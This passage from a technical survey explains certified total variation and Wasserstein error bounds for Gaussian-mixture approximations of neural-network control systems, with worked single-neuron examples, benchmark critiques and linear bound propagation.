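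With cells of width 0.2, every state is within 0.1 of its location. The slope of f is at most 0.8, so f(x) and f(c) differ by at most 0.08, which is 0.8 standard deviations of the noise. Then h is at most 0.283, and each step adds at most erf(0.283), or about 0.31, to the error. This bound is nearly useless because it exceeds 1 after four steps. Reducing the cell width to 0.02 lowers the bound to about 0.032 per step but requires 130 cells instead of 13.

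### Where the bound loses accuracy

These bounds are much larger than the actual errors. In one dimension, we can calculate how much each stage of the proof loosens the bound. We use the step from x(1), which is normal with mean 0.609 and standard deviation 0.1, to x(2), with the cells placed so that 0.609 is a location.

| New error at the second step | Cells of width 0.2 | Cells of width 0.02 |
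|---|---|---|
| Bound, with slope 0.8 assumed everywhere | 0.31 | 0.032 |
| Bound, with the true maximum in each cell | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| Average of s in each cell instead of the maximum | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Actual total variation distance | 0.015 | 0.0002 |

The neuron's slope is 0.8 only at zero and is smaller around 0.609, so a local calculation already tightens the bound. Replacing the maximum with the average halves the remaining bound. Figueiredo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were working on a bound without the maximum, which should give roughly that gain for this system.

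Most of the bound's looseness comes from the absolute value. States to the left of a location have next states a little to the left of the component that represents them, and states to the right have next states a little to the right. These errors nearly cancel in the actual mixture, but the proof adds their absolute values. The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to the cell width, while the true error shrinks roughly with the square of the width, so finer cells make the bound smaller but looser relative to the true error.

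Better mixtures exist in principle. In *On the best approximation by finite Gaussian mixtures*, Ma, Wu and Yang (2024) study one-dimensional distributions blurred by Gaussian noise, which is what a pushforward becomes after the noise step. If the distribution before blurring has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the number of components needed for a total variation error ε grows like log(1/ε). The error can therefore fall exponentially as components are added, whereas the error of a quantized Gaussian falls only like a power of their number. Their construction matches moments by choosing several points in each interval, while quantization puts one point in each cell. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so the exponential rate is the best possible.

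It isn't obvious how to apply the results of Ma and colleagues here. They assume the distribution to be approximated is given, but the pushforward of a Gaussian mixture through a network has no formula. Their rates also hold only up to constant factors, so they don't provide a numerical bound for a certificate.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) makes a different criticism of how such errors are handled. It concerns methods that replace a continuous system with a Markov decision process, a finite model in which a controller chooses among actions. These methods usually compute the approximation error separately and combine it with the result at the end, which makes the guarantee conservative. The alternative is to give each transition probability as a range, so that the error stays with the transition that caused it. The criticism also applies to the total variation bound, because an error in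 a cell from which the system is unlikely to reach an obstacle still adds in full to the bound on the probability of a collision. However, an analysis with ranges starts from a particular question, such as whether the system reaches a target, and each new question needs a new computation, while one total variation bound covers all of them.

### Small noise

D is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation drops from 0.1 to 0.01 in the running example, D can reach 8 with cells of width 0.2, and the error added at each step can exceed 0.9999. Cells would then have to be 0.02 wide to keep the error as low as cells of width 0.2 did before.

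Figueiredo and colleagues found the same pattern on a two-dimensional polynomial system. With a mixture of about 120 components, the bound after one step rose from 0.020 at a noise variance of 1 to 0.061 at 0.1, 0.205 at 0.01 and 0.471 at 0.001.

They add that the mixture can still be very close to the truth when the bound is poor. Their evidence is a set of scatter plots for the Dubins car, a model of a vehicle that drives forward at constant speed and steers. Samples from a mixture of 2,500 to 3,000 components look much like simulated states, even with low noise. But a viewer could not tell a smooth cloud from a few thousand narrow peaks in such a plot. When the noise is much narrower than the gaps between the component means, the mixture is a set of separate peaks, and its total variation distance from a smooth distribution really is close to 1. The plots are evidence only of closeness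 in position, which Wasserstein distance measures.

### Convergence

For any finite number of steps t and any ε > 0, some partitions keep the total variation distance at step t to at most ε. Figueiredo and colleagues prove this assuming that the kernel's density p(y | x) is continuous in x for almost every y. With Gaussian noise, any continuous f meets this condition, including networks built from ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units.

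The proof allows each step an error of ε/t. Half of this is for the probability outside a large cube, which is divided into a uniform grid of small cubes. As the small cubes shrink, every x in a small cube approaches its location c, and p(y | x) approaches p(y | c) at almost every y. By Scheffé's lemma, this pointwise convergence of densities implies convergence in total variation, so s(x, c) goes to zero. A fine enough grid therefore keeps the error inside the large cube below the remaining ε/(2t).

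The argument can be extended to a discontinuous controller that jumps from one action to another, provided the boundary between the actions has zero volume. Cells that straddle the boundary may keep an s close to 1 however small they are, but their total probability shrinks as the grid gets finer.

Many cells of the uniform grid used in the proof cover regions that the state rarely reaches. In their experiments, Figueiredo and colleagues instead split the cells that contribute most to the bound.

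### Four benchmarks

Their experiments cover four systems:

- a two-dimensional linear system that starts from two separate Gaussians and has Gaussian noise ("bimodal"),
- the same linear system with uniform noise and a uniform start,
- an unstable two-dimensional polynomial system,
- the Dubins car, with two position coordinates and a heading.

They compared the bound from their adaptive grid with the bound from a uniform grid with the same number of cells.

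| System | Steps | First step: adaptive / uniform grid | Last step: adaptive / uniform grid | Average: adaptive / uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bimodal linear | 10 | 0.004 / 0.007 | 0.061 / 0.092 | 0.033 / 0.049 |
| Polynomial | 7 | 0.004 / 0.006 | 0.099 / 0.179 | 0.039 / 0.070 |
| Linear, uniform noise | 5 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.041 / 0.048 | 0.022 / 0.022 |
| Dubins car | 5 | 0.028 / 0.99 | 0.198 / 1.00 | 0.101 / 1.00 |

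A bound of 0.061 after ten steps is informative, and so is 0.099 after seven steps of an unstable system. For the car, the bound of 0.198 is weak but still rules out larger errors. Figueiredo and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the adaptive grid is substantially better in all cases. With uniform noise, the two grids perform almost equally well, and the uniform grid is slightly better after the first step.

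The contrast for the Dubins car is probably exaggerated as well. The car starts with standard deviations of about 0.07 in each position coordinate and 0.03 in heading. With the usual equations for the car, the Gaussian formula gives a first-step bound of about 0.10 for a uniform grid that has ten cells per axis and covers four standard deviations on either side of the mean. A value of 0.99 suggests that the uniform grid in the comparison covered a far larger region than the car could occupy at the start, which would give any grid a poor bound.

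The bimodal system is also an odd test because it needs no approximation. It is linear, its noise is Gaussian and it starts as a mixture of two Gaussians, so its state distribution is exactly a mixture of two Gaussians at every step. It would have been ideal for comparing the bound with the true total variation distance, but Figueiredo and colleagues check the bound against simulation for only one event, entering an unsafe region.

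None of the four systems contains a neural network. The theorem applies to networks unchanged, since it only needs the largest h in each cell. Finding that maximum is a modest calculus problem for a polynomial or the equations of a car, but for a network with thousands of weights it requires a certified enclosure of the output over the cell. Any looseness in the enclosure loosens the bound, and these experiments don't measure by how much.

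### Since 2024

Figueiredo and colleagues presented the theorem at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in December 2024. As next steps, they named reducing the number of components with guarantees, tightening the bound, and extending the method to other distances such as Wasserstein. Their 2025 paper took up the Wasserstein distance, and Prattis and colleagues, from the same group, use Wasserstein bounds for their controller. No tighter version of the total variation theorem seems to have followed.

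The main ingredient of the proof does turn up in independent work. *Reinforcement Learning for Discounted and Ergodic Control of Diffusion Processes* (2026) deals with controllers that learn from a version of the state sorted into bins. The analysis there assumes a limit L_T(x) on the total variation distance between the true kernel and the binned one at each state x, and a similar limit L_c(x) on the error in the cost. It combines them as

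L(x) = L_c(x) + (β‖c‖∞ / (1 − β)) L_T(x),

where ‖c‖∞ is the largest possible cost and β is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's cost relative to the present one. With β = 0.95, the kernel error counts 19 times the largest cost. As in the theorem of Figueiredo and colleagues, the error may vary from state to state. A stability assumption, under which the system tends to return from far away, takes the place of the box with mass 1 − ε. The result concerns the controller's cost, though, and gives no bound on the state distribution.

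Adams and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2024 paper, say that the earlier method's bounds generally become uninformative within a few steps. The results in the table above look better than that, and a likely reason is that those systems have more noise. The noise variances were 0.03 for the bimodal system and between 0.01 and 0.06 for the car, compared with 0.0001 to 0.0009 in the two-dimensional systems that Adams and colleagues test.

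In the pendulum network, one of those systems, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first coordinate. If the network maps any state in a cell to a point 0.02 from the image of the cell's location in that coordinate, then D is at least 2 and s is at least 0.68. To keep the new error down to 0.01 per step, the network would have to map nearly every cell to within about 0.00025 of its location's image in that coordinate. Even then, the error would add up to 0.2 over the 20 steps that Adams and colleagues simulate.

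## Bounding the error in Wasserstein distance

The total variation bound needs very fine cells for the pendulum because it divides every displacement by the standard deviation of the noise. A bound in Wasserstein distance involves no such division, so small noise does not weaken it. In 2025, Figueiredo and colleagues used Wasserstein distance to bound the error when any distribution passes through a nonlinear function, and Adams and colleagues then adapted their bound to Gaussian mixtures.

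### What a Wasserstein bound offers

A Wasserstein error can shrink from one step to the next, whereas the total variation theorem carries the old error over in full. If two copies of the single-neuron system start at different states and receive the same noise, the noise cancels when we subtract one state from the other. The neuron multiplies the difference by at most 0.8, so the copies move closer together. But a network with a slope of 3 can triple a Wasserstein error in one step, which no function can do to a total variation error.

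When Figueiredo and colleagues passed whole sets of distributions through their benchmark functions, the bound on the distance after the function was in many cases smaller than the distance they had allowed before it. For the Dubins car, which is unstable, the bound was larger.

A Wasserstein bound of order 2 limits the error in the spread as well as the mean. If some coupling of X and Y has a root mean square distance of ε, subtracting each variable's mean cannot increase that distance, so the two standard deviations differ by at most ε. Adams and colleagues use order 2 in all their experiments because it controls second moments and gives the quantization error a closed form.

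Finally, the Wasserstein distance can measure how close a continuous distribution is to a list of weighted points, whereas the total variation distance between them is always 1. Figueiredo and colleagues needed this property because the approximations in their 2025 paper are discrete.

### The quantization error

Write P for the distribution before the step and P̂ for its quantization, with cells R₁, …, R_N, locations c₁, …, c_N and weights πₖ = P(Rₖ). To bound the distance between P and P̂, we need only one coupling. Draw X from P, find the cell that contains it, and let Y be that cell's location. Y then has the distribution P̂, and the average cost of this plan is a sum over the cells:

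θ_d = (Σₖ ∫_{Rₖ} ‖x − cₖ‖^ρ dP(x))^(1/ρ).

The Wasserstein distance uses the best transport plan, so W_ρ(P, P̂) ≤ θ_d. For order 2, θ_d is the root mean square distance from a state to its location.

If the cells form a Voronoi partition, the bound is exact. Every plan must move X to one of the locations, and this plan always moves it to the nearest one, so no other plan can move it a shorter distance.

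For a Gaussian in one dimension, the integral has a formula. Let the Gaussian have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the cell run from a to b with location c. With u = (a − m)/s, v = (b − m)/s and d = (m − c)/s, the cell contributes

s² [(1 + d²)(Φ(v) − Φ(u)) + (u + 2d)φ(u) − (v + 2d)φ(v)]

to θ_d², where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. For a mixture, we add up the components' contributions, each multiplied by its weight.

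In several dimensions, the squared distance is a sum over coordinates. If the cell is a box and the coordinates are independent, each coordinate contributes a one-dimensional integral times the probability that the other coordinates lie within the box. A Gaussian's coordinates are independent once we rotate the axes to line up with its covariance. The same rotation works for every component of the mixtures here because they all have the covariance of the noise. *discretize_distributions* (2025) describes a Python tool for this step, which quantizes Gaussian mixtures and returns a certified Wasserstein error.

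If the probability is spread evenly over each cell of width h in one dimension, the root mean square distance from the cell's center is h/√12. This rule of thumb gives 0.0577 for cells of width 0.2 and 0.0058 for cells of width 0.02. For x(1) in the running example, with cells of width 0.2 and one location at the mean, 0.609, the exact formula gives 0.0575. The rule is accurate here even though each cell is two standard deviations wide.

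### How far the function stretches a displacement

θ_d measures displacement before f acts. To find the displacement afterwards, Figueiredo and colleagues choose two nonnegative numbers α and β for each location c, such that

‖f(x) − f(c)‖^ρ ≤ α ‖x − c‖^ρ + β.

α limits how much f can stretch the ρ-th power of distances from c, and β is an allowance that does not depend on how far x is from c. Many pairs (α, β) satisfy the inequality, and a larger β usually permits a smaller α.

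Their example is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) at c = 5, where its graph is almost flat. The function's steepest slope is 0.25, at zero, so the pair (0.25², 0) is valid for order 2. However, any straight line from the point at c = 5 to another point on the graph has a slope of at most 0.13, so (0.13², 0) is also valid. With an allowance of 0.4, α can fall to 0.09².

The choice also depends on which x the inequality has to cover. For the single neuron with location c = 0.609, f multiplies the distance from c by at most 0.594 when x is within 0.1 of c, so α can be 0.594² = 0.353 with β = 0. If x can be anywhere on the line, the maximum factor rises to 0.735, at about x = −0.295, and α must be 0.540.

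If f has Lipschitz constant L, the pair (L^ρ, 0) works for every location and every x. Figueiredo and colleagues write α = L, without the exponent, and the published version of Adams and colleagues still has the same error. For L = 2 at order 2, this gives α = 2 when α has to be 4. The Lipschitz bounds that both papers then state are correct, since they match α = L^ρ. The pseudocode of Figueiredo and colleagues also omits an exponent. Its first candidate for the bound is a distance times the largest α, but it should be that distance times the ρ-th root of the largest α. For the neuron at order 2, implementing that line as written gives a factor of 0.64 where the proof requires 0.8, so the bound could be too small.

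### The bound for a known distribution

Suppose that P is known exactly. Write f(P) for its pushforward through f, and f(P̂) for the pushforward of its quantization. For each cell, choose αₖ and βₖ so that the inequality holds for all x in that cell. Then

W_ρ(f(P), f(P̂)) ≤ (Σₖ αₖ ∫_{Rₖ} ‖x − cₖ‖^ρ dP(x) + Σₖ πₖ βₖ)^(1/ρ).

The proof reuses the coupling from the quantization error. Draw X from P and let Y be the location of its cell. Then f(X) has the distribution f(P) and f(Y) has the distribution f(P̂), so (f(X), f(Y)) is a coupling of the two pushforwards. Its average cost is

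Σₖ ∫_{Rₖ} ‖f(x) − f(cₖ)‖^ρ dP(x).

Each x in this sum lies in the cell of its own location, so the inequality only has to hold in that cell. Replacing the integrand by αₖ‖x − cₖ‖^ρ + βₖ and taking the ρ-th root gives the theorem.

Each cell has its own α, weighted by the cell's probability and how far that probability lies from the location. A steep part of the network therefore adds little to the error bound if the state rarely goes there.

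The allowance β helps when f jumps. Suppose the earlier controller switches from left to right inside a cell of probability 0.021, and the next state varies by at most 1 within that cell. The pair (0, 1) is valid, and the cell adds 0.021 to the sum. At order 2, this cell alone brings the bound to √0.021 ≈ 0.145, but it raises the total variation bound by at most 0.021. Order 2 squares distances before averaging them, so a rare but large displacement has a big effect.

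### Adding the noise

In the general model of Figueiredo and colleagues, the next state is f(x, w), so the noise can enter inside the network. They quantize the state and noise as pairs, and their approximation stays discrete at every step. With 100 locations for the state and 100 for the noise, there could be 10,000 pairs. Adams and colleagues give this growth in the number of pairs as the reason for their own method.

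Additive noise does not need to be quantized. Adams and colleagues quantize only the state, apply f to the locations and convolve the result with the noise, which produces the Gaussian mixture from the first section. Because the convolution is exact, the noise adds no error.

Adding the same noise w to both variables in any coupling (U, V) of f(P) and f(P̂) leaves their difference unchanged, because (U + w) − (V + w) = U − V. The Wasserstein distance after the noise is therefore no larger than the distance before it, and the bound for a known distribution also holds for the mixture. Adams and colleagues take this fact from *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport* (Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2022).

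In the running example, the mixture avoids the further 0.0575 that quantizing the noise with cells of width 0.2 would add to the bound at every step.

### One step of the single neuron

The table follows the step from x(1) to x(2), with the same cells as in the total variation example and with order 2.

| Error at the second step | Cells of width 0.2 | Cells of width 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization error, before the neuron | 0.058 | 0.0058 |
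| Bound with slope 0.8 assumed everywhere | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| Bound with a separate α for each cell | 0.034 | 0.0033 |
| Actual distance between the pushforwards, before the noise | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| Actual distance after the noise | 0.004 | 0.00005 |

The bound with a separate α for each cell is within about 5 per cent of the actual distance between the pushforwards. The neuron is an increasing function, so the transport plan in the proof keeps the points in order, and in one dimension no other plan gives a smaller distance. Almost all the looseness comes from the noise. The proof gives a state and its location the same noise, but a better plan can pair a state with a component whose noise partly offsets the difference. As with total variation, finer cells reduce the actual error faster than the bound.

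For cells of width 0.2, the mixture has mean 0.431 and standard deviation 0.119. The bound guarantees that the true mean lies between 0.397 and 0.465, and the true standard deviation between 0.085 and 0.153. The true values are 0.432 and 0.115.

Suppose the noise in this step had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, with x(1) unchanged. The Wasserstein bound would still be 0.034, because it does not depend on the noise. The total variation bound for the same cells would rise from 0.23 to more than 0.99. The Wasserstein bound would also be closer to the actual distance, since narrower noise can offset less of the difference between a state and its location.

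Figueiredo and colleagues report first-step results for three systems, each with a known starting distribution, and use 500,000 samples to estimate the actual distance. Their approximations are discrete, so the reported distances include the error from quantizing the noise. For a layer of three sigmoid units, the global Lipschitz constant gave a bound of 0.202, and constants fitted to each location lowered it to 0.121. The estimated distance was 0.012, about a tenth of the second bound. For Mountain Car, a standard control problem about a weak car climbing a hill, the bound fell from 0.063 to 0.055, against an estimate of 0.026. The third system, four connected water tanks, is linear. Its bound was 0.152 with either kind of constant, against an estimate of 0.082.

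Separate constants cannot help in a linear system. The function stretches distances by the same factor in every cell, so each α equals L^ρ.

### When the distribution is only known to lie in a ball

The theorem for a known distribution covers only the first step. After that, the true state distribution may lie anywhere in the ambiguity ball of radius θ around a mixture Q, so the next bound has to hold for every distribution in that ball.

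The exact set of distributions that the system could reach from the ball is usually impossible to compute. Adams and colleagues point out that it generally isn't convex, so a mixture of two reachable distributions may be unreachable. They enclose the set in a new ball around the next mixture. If the old ball contained the true distribution, the new ball contains the true distribution at the next step.

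To find that radius, let P now be the known center of the ball and P̂ its quantization. Choose αₖ and βₖ so that the inequality holds for every x in the state space, and let α_max be the largest αₖ. Figueiredo and colleagues prove that every distribution P′ within θ of P satisfies

W_ρ(f(P′), f(P̂)) ≤ (α_max (θ + θ_d)^ρ + Σₖ πₖ βₖ)^(1/ρ).

This differs in two ways from the bound for a known distribution. The inequality must hold everywhere, because the true distribution may have probability where P has almost none. The largest α also applies to the whole displacement, instead of each α applying to its own cell.

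The proof has four steps.

1. P′ is within θ of P, and P is within θ_d of P̂. By the triangle inequality, P′ is within r = θ + θ_d of P̂. Some plan therefore connects P′ to P̂ at an average cost E‖X − Y‖^ρ of at most r^ρ, where Y is always one of the locations.

2. The same plan, pushed through f, connects f(P′) to f(P̂). It is enough to bound E‖f(X) − f(Y)‖^ρ for every plan whose cost before f is at most r^ρ. We can picture an opponent who starts with the probability πₖ at each location, may move it anywhere within that budget, and tries to make the displacement after f as large as possible.

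3. Now put a price λ ≥ 0 on displacement before f. For any plan within the budget,

E‖f(X) − f(Y)‖^ρ ≤ λ r^ρ + E[‖f(X) − f(Y)‖^ρ − λ‖X − Y‖^ρ],

because the amount subtracted on the right is at most λr^ρ. The expected value on the right is no larger than what the opponent could get by choosing the best x separately for each location:

Σₖ πₖ supₓ (‖f(x) − f(cₖ)‖^ρ − λ‖x − cₖ‖^ρ).

The search over all distributions has become a search for a good price.

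4. By the choice of αₖ and βₖ, the expression in brackets is at most (αₖ − λ)‖x − cₖ‖^ρ + βₖ. If λ is smaller than αₖ and the state space is unbounded, this grows without limit as x moves away. If λ is at least αₖ, its largest value is βₖ, at x = cₖ. The lowest price that works for every location is α_max. Inserting it gives α_max r^ρ + Σₖ πₖβₖ, and the ρ-th root is the bound.

Figueiredo and colleagues use the stronger result that the best multiplier in step 3 recovers the opponent's maximum exactly, but an upper bound needs only the inequality shown here. On a bounded state space, a smaller multiplier might give a tighter bound, but α_max remains valid.

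A single large α matters so much because the opponent can use the whole budget at the location where f stretches most, even if almost no probability lies there. At order 2, moving a probability π over a distance d uses πd² of the budget r², so the opponent can move a probability of 0.0001 over a distance of 100r. It is therefore better to cover a steep but unlikely location with an allowance, since its β counts only in proportion to its probability.

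Allowances also limit the error bound when the ball is large. Any two outputs of the neuron differ by at most 1.6, so the pair (0, 1.6²) is valid for every location, and the bound never has to exceed 1.6, whatever the radius. In experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues, the bounds for functions with a limited output range stopped rising beyond a certain radius.

Both sides of the theorem's inequality use Wasserstein distance of the same order, so the method can apply the theorem again at every step. Figueiredo and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Ernst, Pichler and Sprungk, in which a bound on the distance before the function is applied gives only a bound on a lower-order distance afterward.

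### The gap at radius zero

When the radius θ shrinks to zero, the ball contains only its center P, but the second theorem generally doesn't give the same bound as the first. Its bound tends to (α_max θ_d^ρ + Σₖ πₖβₖ)^(1/ρ), still with constants that hold everywhere. In the running example with cells of width 0.2, the ball theorem with slope 0.8 gives 0.046 at radius zero, while the theorem for a known distribution gives 0.034.

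The difference arises in the first step of the proof. The later steps use only the fact that the true distribution lies within r of P̂. At radius zero, r equals θ_d, so these steps allow for every distribution within θ_d of P̂, even though only P is possible.

Figueiredo and colleagues illustrate this in the plane, with a function that doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1. P is a point mass at the origin, and the only cell is the whole plane, with location (0, θ_d). Quantization moves the probability by θ_d along the second coordinate, and the function reduces this displacement to 0.1θ_d. But the proof also allows for a point mass at (θ_d, θ_d), which is equally far from the location, along the first coordinate. The function increases that displacement to 2θ_d, twenty times as much.

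The comparison covers only the cost of the plans, before α and β are applied. Both theorems give the same final bound in this example, 2θ_d, because α has to be 4 in both. The final bounds can differ only when the function is nonlinear, as it is in the running example.

A direct use of the triangle inequality closes the gap if f has a known Lipschitz constant L:

W_ρ(f(P′), f(P̂)) ≤ W_ρ(f(P′), f(P)) + W_ρ(f(P), f(P̂)).

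The first term is at most Lθ. The second involves only the known center, so the theorem for a known distribution bounds it, with constants that need to hold only within the cells. As θ goes to zero, the sum approaches the first theorem's bound. For the neuron with a radius of 0.01 around x(1) and cells of width 0.2, the total bound is 0.008 + 0.034 = 0.042, while the ball theorem with slope 0.8 gives 0.8 × (0.01 + 0.0575) = 0.054.

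Both papers apply the ball theorem at every step after the first and do not use this combination. The ball theorem is better when the radius is large and f has a steep part that few states reach, because allowances can then replace L. Since both bounds are valid, a program could compute both and keep the smaller.

### Uncertain noise

Adams and colleagues also place the noise and the starting distribution in ambiguity balls, with radii θ_w and θ₀ around known Gaussian mixtures. With θₜ for the radius at step t, their rule for the next radius is

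θₜ₊₁ = θ_w + (α_max (θₜ + θ_d)^ρ + Σₖ πₖ βₖ)^(1/ρ).

Let (U, V) be an optimal coupling of the true pushforward and its approximation, and let (w, w′) be an optimal coupling of the true noise and its model, drawn independently of (U, V). Then U + w and V + w′ have the required distributions, and the norm of their difference is at most ‖U − V‖ + ‖w − w′‖. The Wasserstein distance between these distributions is therefore at most the sum of the pushforward and noise distances. The noise radius has coefficient one in this bound because f acts before the noise is added.

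The true noise can have any distribution in the ball, not only a Gaussian or a mixture. Suppose the noise in the running example is uniform, with the same standard deviation as the Gaussian model, 0.1. Its 2-Wasserstein distance from the model is 0.1 × √(2 − 2√(3/π)), or about 0.021, so we can keep the Gaussian model and set θ_w = 0.021.

Starting again from the known point x(0) = 1, the state x(1) lies within 0.021 of the normal distribution with mean 0.609. With cells of width 0.2 and slope 0.8, the radius after the next step is

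0.021 + 0.8 × (0.021 + 0.0575) = 0.084.

Cells of width 0.02 reduce the bound to 0.043. With this formula, no number of cells can bring the bound below 0.038, the part that comes from the wrong noise model. A better noise model could reduce it further, for instance a mixture of several narrower Gaussians that approximates the uniform noise. Prattis and colleagues warn that the number of Gaussians needed for an error ε grows like ε^(−n) in n dimensions.

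Prattis and colleagues also distinguish between two meanings of the radius. In their controller, the noise distribution is known, and the radius measures only an approximation error that more computation can reduce. In most distributionally robust control, which plans for the worst distribution in a ball, the radius measures uncertainty about the noise distribution, which takes better data to reduce. The rule of Adams and colleagues adds the two, so a user who sees only the final radius can't tell which one to work on.

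When the noise is known only through samples, the ball has to be built from those samples. Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-To-Propagate*, use two batches. They draw a box around the first batch, cut it into M cells, each with a location, and count how many samples of the second batch fall into each cell. These counts give the weights of the ball's discrete center and a range for each cell's true probability. The radius is the largest transport cost that these ranges allow, with the probability in each cell placed at the worst possible point. A separate limit covers the probability outside the box.

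More samples narrow the ranges, but the radius cannot fall below the part that comes from the size of the cells, so a small ball also requires more cells. The guarantee now holds with a stated confidence over the samples rather than with certainty. This confidence was 99.99 per cent in the experiments, which needed only two or four cells per distribution.

Figueiredo and colleagues use a center that is already a list of weighted points, so it passes through f without new quantization error. With θ_d = 0 and α = L^ρ, the ball theorem just multiplies the radius by L, so a ball of radius θ around the center ends up inside a ball of radius Lθ around the center's image. They choose this version for a motion planner that has to propagate many balls while it searches for a route, and they accept that it can produce much larger balls than the full theorem.

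## How a neural network's error constants are computed

The simplest Wasserstein bound requires only the network's Lipschitz constant, but the sharper bounds require more. The total variation theorem uses the largest distance between f(x) and f(c) in each cell, measured in units of the noise. The Wasserstein theorems use a pair (α, β) for each location c. Calculus gives all of these for a single neuron, but there is no formula for where the output of the much larger pendulum network of Adams and colleagues is furthest from f(c).

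The theorems require an upper bound on the largest deviation, but sampling many states gives only a lower bound. Linear bound propagation gives an upper bound by replacing each neuron with a pair of linear bounds, which are easy to propagate through the rest of the network.

### Enclosing one activation

Suppose we know that the input z of a neuron lies between l and u. On that interval, we draw one line that stays below the graph of the activation function and one that stays above it. For a ReLU unit there are three cases:

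- If l is at least 0, the output equals z, and both lines are the graph itself.
- If u is at most 0, the output is always 0.
- If the interval contains 0 in its interior, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, which gives u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

The graph of tanh is curved, so the lines never coincide with it. To the right of zero it bends downwards, so the chord between the two ends of the interval lies below the graph and every tangent lies above it. To the left of zero, these positions are reversed. If the interval contains zero, the upper line can start at the left end of the graph and touch it at a point to the right of zero. If that point would fall outside the interval, the chord is used instead. The lower line is built the same way from the right end.

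In the running example, the cell around the location 0.609 runs from 0.509 to 0.709. In this cell, the neuron f(x) = 0.8 tanh(x) lies above its chord, 0.432 + 0.564(x − 0.609), and below its tangent at the location, 0.435 + 0.564(x − 0.609). The two lines are 0.003 apart. This gap shrinks with the square of the cell's width, so it is about 0.00003 in a cell a tenth as wide.

### Composing through the layers

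A small network with two ReLU neurons will show how the lines combine:

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

Its graph is a ramp that is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. We want bounds on g for x between −1 and 1.

1. The first neuron's input, x + 1, is never negative on this interval, so its output is exactly x + 1.
2. The second neuron's input runs from −1 to 1. Its output lies above the line x and below the line (x + 1)/2.
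3. The network subtracts the second neuron, so the two lines change roles. The upper limit on g uses the lower line and is (x + 1) − x = 1. The lower limit uses the upper line and is (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2.

So g(x) lies between (x + 1)/2 and 1, and hence between 0 and 1, which is its true range. Interval arithmetic, which records only the smallest and largest value of each neuron, would place the first neuron between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, and conclude that g lies between −1 and 2. Unlike the lines, it does not track that both neurons depend on the same x, so it allows the first to be at its largest while the second is at its smallest.

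The choice of lines also affects the range. If we had used 0 as the lower line for the second neuron, which is equally valid, the upper limit on g would have been x + 1 and the range would have doubled.

In a deeper network, the lines for a neuron depend on the limits of its input, so a program bounds the layers in order, from the first to the output. It can express each bound in terms of x in two ways. Forward propagation computes lines for every neuron in a layer, then combines them to get the next layer's lines. Backward propagation writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then substitutes lines layer by layer until only x is left. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* uses a backward method called CROWN for its neural components because it often gives much tighter bounds with moderately more computation.

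Backward propagation can give tighter bounds than forward propagation because it lets terms cancel before bounding them. Suppose a layer forms r + s and r − s from two earlier neurons r and s, both results are always positive, and the output adds them. The output is then 2r, which doesn't depend on s. Backward propagation adds up the coefficients first, so s has coefficient zero and no line is needed for it. Forward propagation has already used the upper line of s to bound r + s from above and the lower line to bound r − s from above, so its upper limit on the output includes the whole gap between the two lines.

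### What the total variation bound needs

For the total variation bound, the program only needs to find how far f(x) can move from f(c) within one cell. Each bounding function is linear in x, so its largest value on a box is at a corner and takes only simple arithmetic to compute. In the cell around 0.609, the two lines bound f(x) − f(c) between −0.0594 and 0.0564. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, D is at most 0.594, and the cell's kernel distance s is at most 0.23. The bound on the deviation is tight here because the chord meets the graph at the left end of the cell, where the deviation is largest.

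In several dimensions, a program can attach the scaling matrix Σ^(−1/2) to the network as one more linear layer and propagate bounds through it as well. If eᵢ is the largest scaled deviation that the bounds allow in coordinate i, then

D ≤ √(e₁² + … + eₙ²).

The pendulum network's noise has standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.022. If the bounds limit each coordinate's movement within a cell to 0.003, the scaled deviations are at most 0.3 and 0.134, so D is at most 0.33 and s is at most 0.13.

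This formula assumes that both coordinates can reach their extremes at the same x, which may be impossible. The lines also add looseness. Since erf is almost linear for small arguments, an enclosure twice as wide as necessary roughly doubles its cell's contribution to the error bound. Halving the cell removes more than half of the excess when the activations are smooth, because the gap between the lines shrinks with the square of the width.

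### Why the Wasserstein bound needs slopes

With β = 0, the constant α has to limit the ratio of ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ to ‖x − c‖ for every x considered, including those very close to c. The lines from the previous subsections can't guarantee that. In the cell around 0.609, the lower line passes 0.003 below the graph at c. At a distance of 0.0001 from c, it therefore allows a deviation of about 0.003, which is thirty times the distance, while the actual ratio is 0.56. The allowed ratio grows without limit as x approaches c.

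The enclosure has to pass through the point (c, f(c)), with no offset. Figueiredo and colleagues ask for two matrices A₋ and A₊ such that, in every coordinate,

A₋(x − c) ≤ f(x) − f(c) ≤ A₊(x − c).

One way to get such limits is to follow slopes through the network instead of lines. If a neuron's input is z_c at the location and z at some other state, its output changes by the factor (σ(z) − σ(z_c))/(z − z_c), where σ is the activation function. This factor is the slope of the chord between the two points on the graph. For a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no other terms that depend on x,

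f(x) − f(c) = W₂ S W₁ (x − c),

where S is a diagonal matrix holding one chord slope per neuron. The biases cancel in the subtraction. For tanh, every chord slope lies between 0 and 1, and usually in a much narrower range once we know which region z is in.

The inequality with A₋ and A₊ can also hold only on certain regions. The steeper line is the upper one to the right of c and the lower one to the left, so a single pair of linear functions through the location cannot enclose a curved function on both sides of it. In one dimension, we have to cut the region at c. In n dimensions, the location has to be a corner of every region that touches it, which makes 2ⁿ regions around each location. That is 4 for the pendulum but 1,024 for a system with ten dimensions. Figueiredo and colleagues divide the space into regions but don't mention this condition.

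An offset is not always a disaster. For order 2, a limit of the form ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ a‖x − c‖ + b gives the valid pair

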